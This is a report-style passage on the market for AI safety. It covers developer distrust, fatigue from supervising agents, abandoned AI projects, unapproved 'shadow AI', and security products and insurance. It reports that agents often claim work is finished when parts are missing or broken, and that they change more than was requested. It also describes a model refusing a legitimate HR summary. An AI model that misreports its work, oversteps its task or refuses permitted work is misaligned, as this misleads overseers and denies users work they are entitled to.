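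The 2026 answers still show what developers do with their distrust. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that two-thirds of those developing with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. A developer who keeps AI away from the systems where mistakes do serious damage has reduced some of the risk without spending more, and has less reason to pay for a safer model.

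### The work of supervising AI

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) studied mental fatigue among 1,488 US workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), the article on the study, uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI. Of the AI users, 14% said they had experienced it. The question, as Axios quotes it, defined the condition as fatigue that "results from" excessive use or oversight of AI, so people could say yes only if they already blamed AI for their fatigue. It also asked whether they had ever felt this way, so 14% is a poor guide to how many are tired at any one time.

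ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that people whose work involved a lot of AI oversight had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with little. In software development, 18% of workers reported "brain fry", compared with about 9% in management and leadership. Isarta's *Brain Fry* reports that workers' ratings of their own productivity, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.3 with one AI tool to 4.1 with three, then fell to 3.7 with four or more. These figures compare different people at a single point in time, and demanding jobs may cause both the oversight and the fatigue.

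Gabriella Kellerman, one of the researchers, said in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* that the people with brain fry did not have burnout, and that AI often reduced burnout. In a larger survey of 11,749 workers, 67% of regular AI users said AI had improved their job satisfaction and 41% reported a greater cognitive load, so at least 8% reported both, according to BCG (2026).

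The overlap is much larger among software developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. They most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written. The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey platform, then discarded 380 of 583 submissions in quality checks. The survey also excluded people who had given up on agents.

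### Why use and distrust can rise together

Heavier use produces more bad experiences even if the tool stays the same. If one AI answer in 200 misleads a team, the chance of at least one misleading answer in a year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where *n* is the number of answers the team uses that year. The chance is 39% for 100 answers and 63% for 200. Even if the tool improved to one misleading answer in 250, the chance for 200 answers would still be 55%. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, likewise attributes the jump in reported shortcomings to teams "finally running it at a scale where the cracks show". SANS could test this explanation by asking teams how often they used their tools as well as how often the tools misled them.

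People may also be giving AI harder work. In the 2025 SANS survey, the most common use was spotting anomalies. By 2026 it was investigating incidents, where the tool has to work out what happened. If AI gets 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard tasks wrong, increasing the share of hard tasks from 10% to 40% raises the overall error rate from 2.8% to 5.2%, even though the tool is no worse at either kind of task. To detect this, researchers would need to give each year's tools the same set of old tasks.

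Some people use AI because they have to. Axios reports that more employers are making AI use mandatory, and that some measure it in performance reviews. One developer complained to Wu and colleagues that AI created more work than it solved, and said, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." A company that introduced a requirement in one department before another would provide a natural test. If requirements explain why staff who distrust AI still use it, distrustful staff in the department without one should use it much less.

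A faulty tool can still be worth having. If an agent saves a developer ten hours a week but she spends three hours checking its work and two repairing it, she gains five hours and has good reason both to distrust it and to keep it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 76% thought agents justified their cost, although 41% often saw them report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Records of the hours users save and the hours they spend on checking and repairs would show how many save time overall despite the faults.

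All four explanations could be true at once. The SANS figures are consistent with heavier use and harder tasks. Employers requiring AI use is unlikely to be the main cause among software developers, because 71% of daily AI users in Stack Overflow's survey view AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents, although people who like AI also choose to use it more. The difference matters commercially to companies that make AI models, because distrust that grows as a result of growing sales is not much of a threat, and a customer who gains five hours a week is unlikely to leave because of the other five hours.

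### Reliability, relief and safety

SANS asked security staff what they wanted improved, and Wu and colleagues asked developers what one thing they would fix or add. Most answers were about making the tools work better.

| What users want | Share | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that adapt to threats in real time | 51% of security staff (Bromiley) | The model's developer or the security vendor, through more capability |
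| Fewer false positives | 43% of security staff (Bromiley) | The model's developer or the security vendor |
| Better integration with security platforms | 43% of security staff (Bromiley) | The security vendor |
| An agent that gets the work right | 60% of developers' answers (Wu and colleagues) | Mainly the model's developer |
| An agent that shows what it does and why | 13% of developers' answers | The model's developer or the coding tool's vendor |
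| Limits on what the agent may do | 11% of developers' answers | The coding tool's vendor or the employer |
| Mistakes that can be undone | 8% of developers' answers | The coding tool's vendor |

The most popular request in Bromiley's survey was for agents that adapt in real time. That sounds like a request for more AI, although he concludes that practitioners want AI "to do its current job better" rather than more of it.

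Developers showed more interest in control when Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the answers, 59% mentioned limits, visibility or the ability to undo mistakes. One developer wanted it to be "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure", which is close to what alignment researchers want. Demand for such protection may grow as agents work alone for longer, though software around the model could provide much of that protection.

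Fatigue could create demand for safer models, because checking takes paid time. If a developer whose time costs $80 an hour spends five hours a week checking an agent, 46 weeks a year, the checking costs $18,400 a year. A model that made a quarter of those checks unnecessary would save $4,600 a year per developer, probably enough to interest a finance department. But the developer can save the same hours by skipping the checks and keeping the current model. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did the same.

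Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Tired and well-informed users behaved much like the computer users in the NIST interviews, who took the easiest option.

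Fatigue also had little connection with whether developers thought agents were worth the money. For 11 of 12 common faults, such as plausible but wrong output, developers who encountered the fault more often were less likely to consider agents good value. Only one of the ten supervision activities showed the same pattern. The correlations were modest, but they suggest that faults would discourage customers from renewing a product more than the tiring work of supervising it would.

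Researchers mostly propose management changes to reduce fatigue. BCG's researchers advise employers to limit how much AI each person oversees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating staff between tasks with and without AI, and having each agent's work checked by someone who does not benefit from approving it. An employer could do all of this without changing its AI supplier.

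The demand that reaches AI developers is therefore mainly for reliability, and meeting some of that demand also improves safety. The most common reasons software developers stepped in to correct an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). An agent that does what its user meant, stays within the task and reports what it has not finished is more useful and better aligned.

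A model that writes working break-in software for every criminal who asks is reliable for those criminals, but it is not safe. Reliability and safety can also conflict in ordinary work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. But each check-in is another interruption, and developers who found interruptions more demanding were more likely to approve code they did not fully understand.

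Greater reliability can even make users worse at catching mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task in ten, and an alert user catches 90% of them, so 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. A better agent makes a serious mistake in only one task in fifty, but its user has grown used to good work and catches only 40% of them, so 1.2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. The user has a more pleasant job and fewer complaints to pass on to the developer, even though slightly more serious mistakes get through.

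## Abandoned projects and unapproved tools

When an organisation is unhappy with an AI tool, its managers can stop the project, or its staff can do the work with an unapproved tool. Neither response requires anyone to compare the safety of two models, so these responses support the market-pressure argument only if developers still learn something about safety from them.

### Four ways to stop

Headlines about abandoned AI mix up several events. Suppose an insurer tests a system that summarises claims. If it never puts the system to daily use after the trial, the pilot has failed. If it uses the system for a year and then switches it off, it has cancelled a project. If it replaces the system with one from another supplier, it has changed supplier. It has given up AI only if it stops using the technology everywhere.

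These events cost the developer of the underlying model different amounts. A failed pilot costs it little, because a small trial uses the model lightly. A change of supplier may cost it nothing, because the old and new claims systems may run on the same model. Only giving up AI is certain to end the insurer's payments. Some pilots should fail, because a company that tried only ideas certain to work would learn very little.

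### How many projects organisations drop

The most quoted abandonment figure comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works). Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, gave the 42% as the figure for "so far this year", but S&P surveyed its 1,006 respondents in October and November 2024. The figure is therefore now two years old and describes an earlier generation of AI. It also comes from a question about what percentage of projects the organisation had abandoned, not about whether anyone was tired.

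The jump from 17% to 42% probably exaggerates the change, because it counts only companies that abandoned more than half of their projects. If companies' abandonment rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average of 46% puts 42% of companies above 50%, which matches S&P's result. With the same standard deviation, 17% of companies are above 50% when the average is 31%. The average abandonment rate may therefore have risen by about half, from 31% to 46%, while the share of companies above 50% grew to about two and a half times its earlier level.

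In the same two surveys, the share of organisations with generative AI in production also rose, from 41% to 60%. A company can abandon a larger share of its projects and still put more AI into use. If it drops 3 of 10 pilots one year and 9 of 20 the next, its failure rate rises from 30% to 45%, but the number of systems it puts into use rises from 7 to 11.

S&P has since repeated the survey. Hanselman and Johnston (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases*, report that many initiatives remain in limited deployment, although respondents thought most projects delivered value. Their summary gives no new abandonment rate. Mitchell (2026), in *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, reports that in a survey of more than 1,100 senior decision-makers for the company Orgvue, 43% had projects still in pilot and 35% had projects that failed.

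### Gartner's forecast, 18 months on

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only inadequate risk controls are about safety, and Gartner did not say how many cancellations they would cause. The announcement included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but it covered how much they had invested, so it is not evidence about cancellations. Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors rename older products such as chatbots as agents, so some of the cancelled projects may involve chatbots rather than agents.

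In the same announcement as its cancellation forecast, Gartner expected a third of business software to include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, so it was not predicting a retreat from AI. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) shows that Gartner's Japanese branch was still using the cancellation forecast in August 2026, in a talk about how to choose among agent services.

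The deadline is a year away, and the surveys published since June 2025 measure related things. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then fell to 26% in the fourth. The fall could be due to mass cancellations or to respondents becoming stricter about what counts as an agent. KPMG said it did not reflect what the firm was seeing among leading companies. By June 2026, nearly half of 2,145 senior leaders told KPMG that their organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused agents after running costs began to exceed the value produced, according to PPC Land (2026). Their organisations still planned to invest an average of $188 million in AI over the next 12 months, almost the same as in the first quarter.

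The best evidence that safety failures end projects comes from Sinch, which sells communications software. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of the 2,527 decision-makers in Sinch's survey had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it. According to the trade publication CX Dive, nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, 22% named hallucination or risk to the brand, and 16% named an inability to work out what had gone wrong. These are safety failures, and some harmed customers as well as the company.

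The rate was even higher, 81%, among organisations with mature governance. These organisations may notice more faults, or they may run more agents and so have more chances to withdraw one. A rollback can also be temporary, as when a company restores the previous version while it fixes the new one.

BriefGlance's *74% of Enterprises Roll Back AI Customer Agents Due to Governance Failures* reports that 98% of Sinch's respondents were increasing their AI investment in 2026. If everyone answered both questions, at least 97% of those who had withdrawn an agent were also increasing investment. The survey also found that 86% were evaluating or considering new communications providers. Sinch is a communications provider and stands to gain from that answer, but the answer is plausible because a company whose agent leaks customer data is likely to blame whoever sold it the agent, even though the seller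 may not have trained the model.

### Why pilots fail

The venture capital firm Madrona asked buyers directly. Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami (2026), in *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, surveyed 150 decision-makers in May 2026, all at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 83% had turned fewer than half of their AI pilots into full deployments in the previous 12 months. They ranked up to three reasons why pilots had not led to full contracts, and the six most common were:

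| Reason | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of integrating the product with existing systems | 16% | 55% |
| Security, privacy or compliance requirements | 31% | 52% |
| Scrutiny of the return on investment | 17% | 33% |
| Administrative friction during set-up | 5% | 31% |
| Too expensive, or a competitor was cheaper | 9% | 30% |
| Did not work as promised | 10% | 27% |

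Madrona lists integration as the top reason pilots fail because most respondents mentioned it. But nearly twice as many respondents ranked security, privacy or compliance first as ranked integration first. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, security scores 127 and integration 108. Security is therefore arguably the main reason, which supports the market-pressure argument more strongly than Madrona's ranking does.

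However, a product can fail a security review for reasons unrelated to its model. The vendor may lack a certificate that the buyer's auditors require, or may store data in the wrong country. Of two products built on the same model, one could pass and the other fail. Madrona advises software founders to make security and compliance a centrepiece of their products, which can win them contracts without any change to the model.

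The low rank of "did not work as promised" also needs some caution, because a pilot that stalls when nobody can connect it to the customer database doesn't show how well the product would have worked. Madrona also invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in concluding that "the product usually works". But in other surveys, too, most of the reported problems were on the buyer's side. *AI trials flopping due to lack of dedication, says Deloitte* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports on the consulting firm's survey of thousands of managers, which found that real deployments need far more work on infrastructure, integration, security controls and maintenance than pilots do. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. In an earlier study, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) found that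 poor data and tight budgets tied as the leading cause of abandoned projects.

The technology itself causes some failures. The 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations surveyed by Gartner (2026) said 20% of AI uses failed outright. Failures were most common in systems meant to repair themselves and in agents that manage workflows, where leaders expected more than the tools could reliably deliver. A model that did what its users intended in complicated situations would have saved some of these projects. But many leaders said they had expected too much too soon, and 38% blamed poor or missing data.

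As abandonment jumped in S&P Global's surveys, the share of organisations that named security risks as a challenge of generative AI fell by 7 points to 38% (S&P Global, 2025). If fear of AI's risks drove most abandonment, both should have risen. Safety was still relevant, since respondents with above-average failure rates were 77% more likely than the whole sample to be concerned about damage to their reputation. A fifth of respondents also said that a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled, but an organisation with that problem needs to hire or train people, whichever model it uses.

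### What a cancelled project tells the developer

Organisations that drop AI projects mostly go on to pay for others. Between January and April 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in annual revenue. Only 22% of the organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in their plans, but 85% of the leaders of departments such as finance and IT planned to spend more on it in 2026. Of Madrona's 150 respondents, 74% planned to expand their AI budgets and one planned to cut theirs. The consultancy Solvd found that 90% of technology executives expected more investment in experimental AI in 2026 and 72% thought AI projects were likely to be shut down, so at least 62% held both views.

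Gartner treats cancellation as a sign of good management. The organizations it calls "high performers" regularly review their AI projects and discontinue the weak ones, and they reported positive returns from 81% of their initiatives. Part of that success comes from the cancellations themselves, which raise the success rate even if no project improves. A company with six good projects and four bad ones has a success rate of 60%, which rises to 86% if it drops three of the bad ones.

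Organisations that gave up AI altogether are hard to find in this evidence, partly because S&P asked about abandoned projects only in organisations with AI in production or in trials, which excluded firms that had already stopped using it. Nearly 70% of the executives in a survey by the employment company G-P said they would scale back AI budgets in 2026 if projects failed to deliver measurable results, according to Fair Play Talks. Their answer was conditional on business results, not safety, whereas Gartner's 85% were describing their plans.

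A developer can see little of this in its revenue. In an invented example, a retailer runs ten AI projects and pays the same developer $100,000 a year for the model behind each one. The retailer cancels four of them because of data leaks and starts seven new ones, so the developer's revenue from it rises from $1 million to $1.3 million.

A developer that studied cancellations across all its customers would struggle to detect the effect of a safety fault. Suppose customers typically cancel 40% of their projects each year for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, and this share varies by three points either way from year to year. If a safety fault ended another 1% of projects, the rate would rise to 41%, well within the normal variation. The developer would need to know why customers cancelled, and it may not even know who they are if they use the model through another firm's software.

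A developer could learn more from its largest direct customers, since it can ask them why a project ended. It could also learn when customers switch suppliers. Madrona found that 77% of organisations re-evaluate their AI vendors at least every six months or on a rolling basis, so buyers often compare products. A developer that loses several of these reviews to the same rival will want to know why, but it will learn that safety mattered only if the buyers considered safety and gave it as a reason.

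### The compliance budget

When a project ends or an approved tool disappoints, employees still have work to do. *The Compliance Budget*, a 2008 paper by the security researchers Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham, explains how employees often decide whether to follow security policies. The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large companies, who weighed the time and trouble a rule took against the good they thought it did.

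The paper compares people's willingness to follow rules to a financial budget. Following each rule uses up some of it, and people stop complying when the effort exceeds what they will bear. An employer can make the budget go further by making rules easier to follow, or enlarge it by convincing staff that the rules prevent real harm. If an employer adds rules without doing either, staff may just break different ones.

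A human resources officer might put up with 30 minutes of security effort a week, of which passwords and log-ins take 10. If each task takes two minutes longer with her employer's approved AI assistant than with a public chatbot, and she does eight tasks a day, she will have used up the other 20 minutes by Tuesday morning.

A single refusal can use up the whole budget. Suppose she asks the assistant to summarise a harassment complaint, and it declines because the complaint quotes abusive messages. Summarising the complaint is a normal part of her job and would take 45 minutes by hand. If she uses the public chatbot instead, she sends the names of the complainant and the accused to a company that may have no contract with her employer.

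This is a problem for the market-pressure argument, because a safer model may refuse more often. If a safer model wrongly refused 2% of legitimate tasks and its rival refused 0.2%, an employee with 40 tasks a week would be wrongly refused about every nine days by the safer model and about every three months by the rival. The employer showed demand for safety by buying the safer model, but its staff decide which model gets the difficult tasks. Safer models don't have to refuse legitimate tasks, though, and a developer that reduced these refusals without helping criminals would make its model easier to choose and to keep using.

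### How much AI use is unapproved

Security staff often call unapproved AI use "shadow AI". Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools and that workers share sensitive business and customer information with public AI. In S&P's survey of 589 people in late 2024, 19% were using unapproved tools. Unapproved use has probably grown, but the two surveys asked different people, so comparing their figures is a poor way to measure the growth.

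Employers find it hard to measure unapproved AI use. SecurityBrief's *CISOs warn AI adoption outpaces ability to secure it* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 300 North American security leaders surveyed for the security company Pentera had limited visibility of how their organisations used AI. The problem may be getting worse. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) reports that the share of SANS respondents who could not see where AI was running rose from 56% to 63% in a year.

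In Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026), 90% of more than 650 senior security leaders said they had visibility of their organisation's AI, and 59% had confirmed or suspected shadow AI, meaning AI used outside the organisation's rules. At least 49% were therefore in both groups. For many of them, "visibility" probably meant a list of the tools the organisation had bought.

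In September 2026, the technology publisher O'Reilly Media asked 209 security professionals what their co-workers did, which was a more useful question. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that over half said colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. At organisations with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% called the practice widespread, compared with 35% at those with a basic policy. The figure for organisations with no policy was close to 35%.

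An 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance, even in a survey this small, but the policy may not have caused it. Organisations that write thorough policies may also train their staff better or buy better tools, and employees may hide unapproved use more carefully where the rules are strict. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly argues that staff who don't know which tools they may use, or whether data may leave the company, turn to whatever gets the job done. This fits the compliance budget, since an employee who must work out what a vague policy permits spends effort before she starts.

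Even if comprehensive policies halve widespread unapproved use, they are spreading too slowly to reduce it much overall. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. If those extra 10% of organisations had moved from a basic policy, and policy explained the whole gap O'Reilly found, the share of organisations with widespread unapproved use would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

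Expertise doesn't reliably make people follow the rules. The developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely than others to approve risky actions without close review. Technology managers can also share their colleagues' view of the approved tools. One IT manager at a manufacturing company told S&P that buying an AI product for everyone would not give "any benefit over a free product like ChatGPT". An employee who agreed with him would see little reason to wait for an approved product.

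Employees rarely tell their employers about these choices. Neon Cyber, which sells browser security, found that employees never reported 82% of the AI-related incidents they were involved in. A model's developer is even less likely to hear that an employee switched to another tool because the model was slow or refused a task. If the employee pays for her own subscription to the other tool, its developer earns extra revenue because the tool was more convenient.

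### When a restriction adds risk

Moving to an unapproved tool can increase the risk even if the model is the same. Markovic notes that most AI providers promise not to train models on data from business accounts, but a personal account may lack both that promise and the employer's monitoring. The human resources officer could therefore get the same summary with less protection.

A restriction that makes the approved tool safer can make the organisation less safe if it leads staff to use unapproved tools. Suppose the approved tool leaks data in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and unapproved tools leak in 10 of every 10,000. If staff do 5% of their AI work outside the approved tool, the overall rate is 1.45 leaks per 10,000 tasks. The employer then adds restrictions that halve the approved tool's leak rate but make it slower and more likely to refuse requests. If the outside share rises to 20%, the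 overall rate rises to 2.4. The restrictions reduce the total risk only if the outside share stays below 10%.

*Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026) argues that outright bans on unapproved AI tools make companies less safe. Whether they do depends on how much more dangerous those tools are than approved ones, and a November survey for BlackFog, which sells software to control AI use, suggests that approved tools are not very safe either. *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026) reports that the survey covered 400 security decision-makers at large companies in the UK and US. Among organisations that had a data incident, 77% said an approved tool was involved, according to *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026).

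Approved tools could still be less risky per task, because staff may use them far more. BlackFog's 77% is a share of organisations, but suppose for illustration that approved tools caused 77% of incidents and unapproved tools 23%. Unapproved tools would then be 2.7 times as risky per task if staff used approved tools for 90% of tasks, but about 30% less risky if they used them for 70%. Employers who can't see how much AI use is unapproved can't tell which kind is riskier. They are also more likely to notice a leak from a tool they monitor.

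### Approved tools that staff want to use

Employers could instead approve tools as good as the ones staff find for themselves. The compliance budget suggests this should work. If the approved assistant is as fast as the public chatbot and refuses no more legitimate tasks, the human resources officer loses nothing by following the rule and has little reason to break it. Some staff may also use unapproved tools because they have no approved one. In S&P's late-2024 survey of employees, 42% of respondents lacked access to AI assistants or agents.

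O'Reilly's survey offers only indirect support, because it compared policies, not the quality of tools. An employer could test whether quality matters by giving a better assistant to a random half of its departments, keeping the rules the same everywhere, and checking whether unapproved use falls more in that half. The employer would need to check network records as well as ask employees, since few people volunteer that they broke a rule.

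Keeping approved tools as good as unapproved ones is hard, however. In Madrona's survey, 48% of respondents said an AI purchase took at least six months from the first meeting to a signed contract. A public chatbot may have improved several times by then, so the approved tool can be out of date when staff receive it. An employer could shorten its security review, but that would leave less time to find out whether the tool was safe. If the employer approves only tools that staff would have chosen anyway, it can choose on safety only when staff like more than one of them.

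## Buying protection around the model

Organisations that worry about AI but want to keep it can pay another company to make it safer. In the Logicalis survey, 94% of respondents planned to rely over the next two to three years on managed service providers, which run or supervise a customer's technology. By the overlap rule, at least 37% of respondents planned this and also often wished AI did not exist.

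However, the 94% is a poor measure of concern about safety. Respondents planned to use the providers for governance, scaling and sustainability, so the figure could include a company that only wanted help rolling out a chatbot. The release from Logicalis, which sells such services, gives no budget figures for them. A lack of expertise probably explains much of the demand, since only 44% of respondents said they fully grasped the risks of AI adoption.

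The providers may not understand those risks either. SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) reports that they are taking on AI risks, often without clear frameworks. In an ISACA poll it cites, 56% of respondents were unsure how long they would need to shut down an AI system during a security incident. A provider with staff on call could speed up the shutdown. It could also choose the model for its customers, and it would see more failures than any single customer. But a provider that charges a fixed fee has reason to prefer a cheap model unless its customers ask for a safer one or it has to clean up after failures.

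### What the products do

Besides managed services, organisations can buy several kinds of software and financial protection.

| Product | What it does | Risk it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | An outside firm runs or supervises the organisation's AI | Mistakes and slow responses due to a lack of expertise |
| Usage control | Finds the AI tools that staff use, and blocks or records what they send | Data leaks through careless or unapproved use |
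| Application security | Checks what goes into a model and what comes out | Attacks that trick the model, and harmful or confidential output |
| Gateway | Passes all requests to models through one checkpoint | Unauthorised access and runaway costs |
| Governance platform | Keeps records of AI systems, their risks and who approved them | Fines, and systems that nobody is responsible for |
| Insurance | Pays after certain losses | The cost of a failure to the organisation |
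| Indemnity | Commits a supplier to paying certain legal claims | Lawsuits, especially over copyright |

An indemnity is the only one of these protections that makes the model's developer pay for a failure. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims. For most other losses, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are comparable. A customer that pays $1 million a year and suffers a $3 million leak could recover at most a third of its loss, even if the developer were at fault.

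Indemnities can be expensive for a developer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed some with no cap. But indemnities that cover only intellectual property give the developer a strong reason to avoid copyright claims and a much weaker one to prevent leaks or dangerous behaviour.

### What worried buyers ask for

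In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of security leaders and staff were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security, and 44% were extremely or very concerned about third-party models such as ChatGPT. The second figure includes only strong concern, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Darktrace, a cybersecurity company, surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025.

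Respondents' most common worries about AI use were exposure of sensitive data (61%), breaches of data security or policy (56%) and misuse of AI tools (51%), according to Darktrace. These are mainly risks to the buyer, and software that controls what staff and agents can access would reduce them whichever model the organisation used. Only 37% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than the year before, although writing a policy costs much less than most security software.

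The respondents' buying preferences favour established security companies. 85% preferred managed providers to in-house teams for security operations, and 93% preferred to get new security tools as part of a broader platform. Both questions were about security in general, not only AI. Darktrace sells such a platform and, according to MSSP Alert, launched a product for securing AI at the same time as the survey.

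Vanson Bourne, the research firm that Logicalis used, found similar demand in a larger 2026 survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The same share wanted faster authorisation of AI projects. Since 91% of those who wanted faster authorisation also wanted more effective controls, about 79% of all respondents wanted both. These respondents are natural customers for software that automates approvals. A safer model might also speed up approval, but only if the people responsible could tell that it was safer.

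Many of these companies also reported spending on protection. Security, privacy, governance and compliance was the most common area of heavy AI investment, reported by 47%. Demand for better controls was lower at the largest companies (70%) than at those with revenue of $5 billion or less (90%). The largest companies, which have the most influence over developers, may therefore already have more of the protection they want.

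### A small, fast-growing market

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% in a year, and $4.8 billion in 2027. Its definition covers software and platforms that help organisations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations. The 2026 forecast includes $508 million for application security, $433 million for usage control, $275 million for governance platforms and $251 million for gateways. Almost half of the total is listed as "other".

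Gartner (2026) expected customers to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. For every $100 of that spending, they would spend about $4.40 on securing AI, up from about $4 in 2025. Organisations would spend about 11 cents on securing AI for every $100 of total AI spending, which a May forecast by Gartner (2026) put at about $2.6 trillion for 2026. This second comparison is less fair because more than half of that total is for infrastructure such as data centres, which most users of AI never buy.

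Gartner's May forecast includes a much larger figure, $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", but Software Strategies Blog explains that most spending in this area is on security tools that use AI, for instance to detect ordinary attacks. Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture* notes that the narrower forecast leaves such tools out.

In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast AI governance spending of $492 million in 2026. Gartner's August figure for governance platforms was $275 million, perhaps because it used a narrower category or had lowered its forecast. The August definition covers only software and platforms, so organisations' total spending on protection is higher once managed services, insurance and staff time are included.

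### When protection replaces a safer model

Two products are substitutes if owning one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Add-on controls can be either a substitute for a safer model or a complement to it. In the earlier example, a model costing $1 million a year had a 6% chance each year of a $3 million data leak, and a safer one costing $1.1 million had a 2% chance. Suppose the organisation can also buy a filter for $60,000 a year that stops 80% of leaks from either model.

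| Choice | Model | Filter | Expected leak losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | $1,000,000 | None | $180,000 | $1,180,000 |
| Safer model | $1,100,000 | None | $60,000 | $1,160,000 |
| Cheaper model with filter | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 | $1,096,000 |
| Safer model with filter | $1,100,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $1,172,000 |

Without the filter, the safer model is the better buy by $20,000. Once the filter is available, the best choice is the cheaper model with the filter. The most the organisation would pay for the safer model's lower risk falls from $120,000 to $24,000, below the $100,000 its developer charges. The organisation still spends money because of a safety worry, but the safer model's developer loses the sale.

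Insurance can have an even stronger effect. If a policy covers the whole cost of a leak and costs the same with either model, the safer model saves the buyer nothing. An insurer that priced by model would have the opposite effect. If it charged 25% more than the expected loss to cover its costs and profit, insurance would cost $225,000 with the cheaper model and $75,000 with the safer one. An organisation that wanted insurance would then pay up to $150,000 extra for the safer model, more than the $120,000 it would pay without insurance.

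Software can be a complement too. A gateway that sends similar tasks to several models and records their failures could help a buyer notice which model is safer, and could make switching easier.

Liability insurance could also make the price of using a model reflect some of the risk to third parties. In the earlier example of a criminal attack, the safer model halved a 0.1% yearly chance of $500 million of damage to outsiders. If the organisation were liable for that damage, an insurer that set premiums according to the model used would pass on part of the $250,000 expected yearly benefit as a lower premium. But the largest specialist AI policies pay out up to $50 million, according to Allen, so the safer model would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $25,000 a year.

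### Policies that exclude AI

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Older business policies often covered AI losses because nothing in them mentioned AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, which pay for harm to outsiders. Of two narrower versions, one applies only to harms such as defamation, and the other to physical harm from a company's products or finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

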